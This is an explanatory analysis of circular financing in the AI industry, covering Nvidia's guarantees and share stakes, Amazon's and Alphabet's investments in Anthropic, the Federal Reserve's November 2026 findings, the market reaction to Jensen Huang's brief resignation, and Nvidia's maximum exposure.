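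Nvidia's guarantees help customers. They cover $105 billion for the Ohio site and $3.5 billion for AI clouds' data center leases, according to Jon Peddie Research. If there were a 30 percent chance of default and landlords recovered half of the guaranteed amount, the guarantees would cost Nvidia about $16 billion on average. Adding the full $108.5 billion to Nvidia's share purchases greatly exaggerates the likely cost, but leaving the guarantees out would omit the support that may affect future sales most.

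Longer payment terms are closer to an ordinary loan. Tunguz notes that the average time Nvidia waited for payment rose from 45 to 60 days. At that quarter's revenue, the 15 extra days amount to about $16 billion of extra credit to customers. Some of that credit went to investment-grade buyers that could have borrowed elsewhere, so it probably caused few extra sales.

### Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic

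Other suppliers besides Nvidia also own part of their customers. Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, applies the same criticism to Amazon and Alphabet, which sell computing power to Anthropic and also own large stakes in it. Amazon invested $8 billion in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026. In 2026, Alphabet added $10 billion to its earlier investments. Both have promised to buy more after Anthropic's stock market listing.

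Baker sees a direct effect (a in the formula), because Anthropic can spend the cash on its investors' data centers, and an indirect one (m), because backing from such large companies gives other investors confidence. He adds that there is nothing wrong with investing in a promising startup that happens to be a customer.

The direct effect could have been substantial earlier in the year. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The growth rates in the same article imply about $33 billion for the first nine months. The $15 billion that Amazon and Alphabet invested in 2026 is nearly half of that. But at the third quarter's rate, customers pay Anthropic $15 billion in less than three months.

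The investments also look small next to Anthropic's orders. Nolan reports that Anthropic has secured $200 billion of capacity on Google's own AI chips, of which Alphabet's $10 billion would cover 5 percent. As with Nvidia and CoreWeave, the important question is how much other money the investment attracted.

Baker's stronger point is that these companies' profits include unrealized gains on their AI investments. Amazon and Alphabet record such gains when Anthropic's value rises, as Nvidia does when its own stakes rise. ProMarket reports that Amazon's gain on Anthropic was $16.8 billion in one quarter, more than the growth in its operating income. Baker calculates that such gains made up about half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet's gains on Anthropic and SpaceX came to $77 billion, about a third of its earnings over the past year.

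These gains make both companies look cheaper than they are. Amazon trades at 21 times its reported earnings but, by Baker's estimate, at close to 40 times its profits from operations. He puts Alphabet's ratios at about 15 and 20. An investor who treats the gains as regular income could overvalue both companies.

A supplier's new investment can increase the reported value of its old one. Suppose a cloud provider owns $10 billion of shares in a developer, then joins other investors in buying new shares at twice the previous price. It may record a $10 billion gain on the old shares, even if it spent only $1 billion on the new ones. The new price is reasonable evidence of what the developer is worth if outside investors buy most of the new shares, but much weaker evidence if suppliers do.

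### What AI users pay

Supplier money is less of a concern if the people and businesses that use AI pay enough to cover its costs. Their spending has grown fast. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $20 billion in 2025, according to IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $30 billion in April 2026, and its third-quarter revenue implies an annual rate of $68 billion.

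Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million that quarter, so its revenue covered about 97 percent of its operating costs, which should include most of the computing power it rented. Suppliers' money is therefore unlikely to be paying for most of Anthropic's computing. Some of its customers are probably startups that spend investors' money, but Nvidia and the cloud providers are not the main source of that money.

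Revenue further up the supply chain is weaker evidence of demand. Nvidia cites cloud providers' backlog of more than $2 trillion in signed orders as proof, but much of it may come from a few AI developers. Anthropic alone had about $895 billion of spending commitments in November, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of its revenue at the current rate, so it can pay only if it keeps growing quickly or raises much more money.

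Adding AI developers' revenue to their suppliers' revenue also counts the same money more than once. If a user pays Anthropic $10 and Anthropic pays Amazon $8 of it for computing, the two companies together report $18 of revenue, but the user has paid only $10. IEEE ComSoc warns that the market is more fragile when cloud providers get so much of their revenue from a few unprofitable developers than it would be if they had many profitable customers.

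AI users still pay far less than companies are spending on data centers. Anthropic's current annualized revenue and OpenAI's 2025 revenue add up to $88 billion, about 11 percent of what the five largest hyperscalers expect to invest in 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair because data centers last for years and also support advertising, search and other cloud customers. But the gap is so large that AI spending could prove excessive even if no supplier had funded a customer.

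## What happens if the supplier money stops

Supplier money could stop because a customer fails, or because the supplier becomes less willing or able to provide it. The damage could exceed the sum withdrawn, since lenders and landlords also rely on the supplier's backing. Investors had to consider this risk in November 2026, when Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia as it expanded its support for customers, resigned as chief executive for 11 days.

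### How one failure spreads

Suppose a supplier has backed several AI cloud companies. Each owns $100 of chips, paid for with $10 from its founders, $20 from the supplier for shares and $70 of loans. The supplier has also guaranteed $15 of each company's rent, and each company buys another $30 of chips a year. An AI developer then stops paying one of the cloud companies, Company A, which fails.

1. The supplier loses $30 a year of sales to Company A. At a gross margin of 75 percent, that is $22.50 of profit.
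2. The supplier's shares in Company A fall from $20 to zero.
3. The landlord finds a new tenant at a lower rent and recovers $5 of the guaranteed $15, so the supplier pays the other $10.
4. Lenders seize the chips and sell them for $60, losing $10. Some buyers take these used chips instead of new ones, which costs the supplier more sales.
5. The extra supply pushes down prices, so a similar set of used chips now sells for only $45.
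6. Company B has to refinance its own $70 loan. Its customers are all paying on time, but lenders will still lend only $10 more than the chips would fetch. They offer $55, and Company B must find $15 elsewhere or fail too.

The supplier loses $52.50 on Company A in the first year, not counting the new-chip sales it loses to used chips. It could save Company B by investing the missing $15, but it would be putting more money into its customers just as its own sales were falling. If it refuses, other investors may take that as a bad sign and stay away too.

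If chips are still scarce, the losses don't spread beyond Company A, because another company will pay nearly the old price for the chips. Chips were scarce in August 2026, when CoreWeave reported rising rental prices even for old ones.

A supplier can also lose money on its shares in a customer long before that customer fails. Jacobides (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something*, notes that CoreWeave more than doubled its revenue in the third quarter. But at the November 23 closing price, the CoreWeave shares that Nvidia bought for $2 billion in January were worth about $1.1 billion.

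### Why the losses arrive together

Many of these companies depend on how much people and businesses pay to use AI. IEEE ComSoc warns that if AI revenue, prices or data center use fell short, losses could spread through chipmakers, AI developers, cloud companies and private lenders at the same time.

This makes the average loss a poor guide to the danger. Suppose a supplier guarantees $10 for each of ten customers. Each has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, and the supplier would lose $5 on each default. Its average total loss is $5, whether or not the customers' fortunes are linked. If they are independent, the chance that five or more default is about 1 in 600. If they all depend on the same AI demand, so that either all or none default, the supplier has a 1 in 10 chance of losing $50.

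### What the Federal Reserve found

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined these links in its Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026. The report included a section on data center debt for the first time, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The Fed's description of circular financing centers on borrowing. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports the Fed's finding that chipmakers often guarantee the future value of chips that AI companies pledge as collateral, which helps those companies borrow to buy the chips. Chipmakers and hyperscalers also often buy shares in the same companies, and the Fed calls this combination circular financing. Broadcom's support for Anthropic's chip leases closely resembles it, but Nvidia's purchase of Meta shares does not, because it came with no guarantee.

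The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of obligations that seven large companies, including Nvidia and Meta, do not record as debt. These obligations are leases that have not started, purchase contracts and guarantees. The total is the most the companies could owe over many years, with no discount for future payments.

Very little of that $3 trillion is support for other companies. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and found $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase contracts and $115 billion of guarantees. Guarantees were about 4 percent of the total, or 7 percent after adding Nvidia's later guarantee for OpenAI in Ohio. But the leases and purchase contracts can also spread losses, because developers and suppliers borrow against them.

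Other figures in the Fed's report show how much lenders have at stake:

- Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.
- Such debt made up about 31 percent of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.
- The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to a broad group of borrowers that includes large technology firms, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities.

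The Fed wrote that the largest technology firms "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn" through their links to weaker companies. It also said investment could soon outpace the telecom boom of the 1990s, although the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until this year.

Still, the Fed judged the banking system to be sound and resilient overall. It described the AI links as a way losses could spread in a downturn, but it did not forecast one. The Fed also surveyed 23 people at banks, funds and other financial firms, and 87 percent of them named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May. But respondents expected the worst consequences to come from cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt.

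Fed governor Michael Barr was more concerned that complex financing can make selloffs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". If investors cannot tell which AI cloud companies depend on a failing customer, they may sell shares in all of them.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on November 12 after reports about his personal relationships, one of which raised national security questions. Chief financial officer Colette Kress became interim chief executive, and the board reinstated Huang on November 23. If AI cloud companies depended heavily on Nvidia's support, and investors thought a new chief executive might reduce it, the companies' shares should have fallen when he left and recovered when he returned, which is roughly what happened.

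| | November 12, before the market opened | November 23, at the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | −10.3% | +31.1% |
| CoreWeave | −13.6% | +22.4% |
| Nebius | −20% | Up more than 20% |
| IREN | Lower (about −8% later that morning) | +23.5% |
| Dell | About −7% | +20.9% |

Jun Bei Liu, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Ten Cap, said Nvidia sponsored almost all the AI cloud businesses in "this circular financing world", so its troubles had serious implications for them. Most of the early prices come from The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia, AI stock prices suffer as CEO Jensen Huang steps down*, and most of the closing prices come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026).

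But the premarket prices exaggerate the effect of the resignation. Nebius had just said that its 2026 revenue would be at the low end of its forecast. CoreWeave had jumped about 25 percent the day before on good results, so some investors were probably taking profits. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds* (2026) reports that CoreWeave was down only 6.4 percent later that morning, at $56.87. The article also cites reports that the company planned to borrow at least another $4 billion, which may have worried investors too. CoreWeave's shares rose slightly over the whole week, according to Baker.

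Nvidia's shares also recovered some of their losses on November 12. By mid-afternoon they had risen 8.8 percent from the opening price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Rises 8.8% Despite Jensen Huang Resignation and Board Probe* (2026), but they were still nearly 10 percent below the previous day's close.

Much larger losses came the following week. By November 20, CoreWeave had fallen 35 percent from its close the day before the resignation, and Nvidia had fallen about 31 percent. *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced record revenue on November 17, but that its chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors the board did not intend to bring Huang back. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026) reports that the slide in technology shares had also pushed the S&P 500 into a correction,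 usually defined as a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent peak.

Investors had other reasons to sell AI stocks. Democrats had won the midterm elections, which made tighter limits on data centers more likely. Investors also doubted whether AI spending would pay off, and several government bodies were investigating Nvidia.

Shares in Dell, which makes AI servers, rose almost as much as CoreWeave's in the rally on November 23, although Dell is not known to rely on Nvidia's support. The comparison is imperfect because Dell would also lose sales if AI clouds stopped expanding, but investors seem to have been buying shares in AI hardware companies in general, with little regard to Nvidia's financing.

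CoreWeave's stock recovered less than Nvidia's. On November 23 it closed at $48.38, still 20 percent below its price before the resignation, while Nvidia's was less than 10 percent below. If fear of losing Nvidia's support had caused most of CoreWeave's fall, Huang's return should have reversed more of it.

CoreWeave had also been in trouble while Huang was still in charge, and Nvidia's support had not been enough to keep lenders confident. *The Big Problem With AI* (Baker, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares lost more than 25 percent in one week of October and another 11.7 percent in the next, and that the yield on its long-term debt exceeded 16 percent.

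### Would a more cautious Nvidia sell fewer chips?

During Huang's absence, Baker predicted that demand for Nvidia's chips would "fall off sharply" under a chief executive less willing to finance customers. He also argued that anyone who thinks Huang is essential to the AI boom must think it is a bubble, because customers who can earn a good return on AI chips should want them whoever runs Nvidia.

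Investors can value Huang for other reasons, though. Kim Forrest, chief investment officer at Bokeh Capital Partners, described him as "essentially the product manager of his company". Nvidia could lose sales to rivals with better chips even if total demand didn't fall. Before the market opened on November 12, AMD's shares were up 2 percent and Broadcom's 1.4 percent, because investors thought the two companies might gain from Nvidia's problems. Those shares would probably have fallen if investors had generally feared that AI companies would stop buying chips.

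The size of the fall in Nvidia's share price also suggests that investors were worried about more than its financing. Nvidia expected about a quarter of its business next year to come from the AI developers it supports. If its value were proportional to its sales, permanently losing all of that business would have cut its share price by about 25 percent, but the price fell 31 percent.

Huang's absence was a weak test of Baker's prediction. Nvidia's signed guarantees remained binding, and Kress had defended the financing in August, so investors had little reason to expect her to end it. Baker noticed that the hyperscalers were carrying on "as if nothing had happened", but he thought they might later scale back their plans to borrow.

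According to Jacobides, Nvidia's support might be useful without creating false demand. Several companies may benefit from investing together, but each has good reason to wait for the others, and a promise from Nvidia gets them started. After that, he argues, the projects need repeat business at prices that cover the chips, electricity and financing. By this reasoning, construction would slow at first if Nvidia became more cautious, but demand would collapse only if the repeat business failed to appear.

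That will require a lot of paying users. Jacobides cites an estimate from the BCG Institute, part of Boston Consulting Group, that annual spending on AI outside China would have to reach about $2.6 trillion by 2030 to support the planned data centers.

Economists also disagree about what an AI bust would do to the wider economy. Baker reports that Jason Furman expects a modest effect, with lower investment reducing GDP by 0.3 percent and a $10 trillion fall in share prices reducing consumer spending by about 1 percent of GDP. Baker and Jared Bernstein expect a serious downturn, and Baker argues that AI enthusiasm has inflated shares far outside the technology sector. These forecasts assume that the whole boom ends, which would take much more than Nvidia withdrawing its support.

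### Which customers could cope

Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, asks what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing collapsed. The image of one block bringing down the rest is reasonable for companies whose lenders rely on Nvidia, but Meta does not depend on that financing.

If Nvidia sold all its Meta shares, Meta would lose no cash. The banks in Meta's forward sale would still owe it about $24.9 billion. Nvidia's 4.8 million shares are about 0.2 percent of the company, so selling them should have little lasting effect on the share price. Meta would have more trouble if CoreWeave or Nebius failed, because it has contracts to rent computing power from both. Even then, Meta has enough money to rent elsewhere or buy the failed company's chips from its lenders.

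CoreWeave could probably survive without new money from Nvidia, but it might have to grow more slowly. Its interest costs were about four times its operating profit in the third quarter. This overstates its risk of default, because operating profit is measured after depreciation, which uses no cash. It also has contracts with Meta and other customers that lenders value more than Nvidia's stake. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to fund its capital expenditure while it is still paying for half-finished data centers.

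A company still waiting for a guarantee is more exposed than one that already has it. Nvidia had not signed its proposed guarantee for Nscale's West Virginia campus when the talks became public. If Nvidia decided not to sign, Nscale might not find lenders before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI is better protected in Ohio, where Nvidia has already signed a guarantee.

Nvidia's promises to buy computing power may also give AI cloud companies less protection than they seem to. According to Jacobides, the commitments take effect only after the cloud company has secured financing and Nvidia has accepted the finished capacity. If lenders pull out before then, Nvidia owes nothing, and the cloud company loses the commitment just when it needs it. Switching to another chipmaker would also be hard, because the company would need financing for the switch.

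### The most Nvidia could lose

Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 26 and its November results set upper limits on several of these losses.

| What Nvidia has at risk | Maximum | Date of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in other companies | $99 billion | July |
| Promised share purchases | $25 billion | July |
| Guarantee for OpenAI in Ohio | $105 billion | November |
| Guarantees for AI clouds' leases | $3.5 billion | August |
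| Commitments to buy AI clouds' capacity | $32 billion | November |
| Money that customers owe it | $63.1 billion | July |
| Total | About $328 billion | |

The total is roughly a year and a half of Nvidia's pre-tax profit at its recent pace, excluding gains on investments. The total doesn't include the Meta shares, which Nvidia agreed to buy later. The commitments to AI clouds fell by $4 billion between August and November.

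Nvidia could not realistically lose all of this at once. The Ohio guarantee does not begin until 2028, some of the shares it holds are in companies such as Intel that do not depend on its support, and many of the customers that owe it money have good credit. If Nvidia lost half the value of those shareholdings, a quarter of what customers owe it and all of its commitments to AI clouds, the cost would be about $97 billion, which would be painful but affordable.

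These limits do not cover lost sales. The AI developers that Nvidia supports could account for about $174 billion of its revenue next year. At a gross margin of 75 percent, losing those sales would cost Nvidia about $130 billion in gross profit, unless other customers bought the chips.

Nvidia would also still have to pay its own suppliers. If sales fell and it could neither use nor cancel a quarter of its $279 billion in supply commitments, it would have to pay about $70 billion for supplies it did not need. Cisco had the same problem in 2001, when it lost more on unsold inventory than it had lent to its customers.
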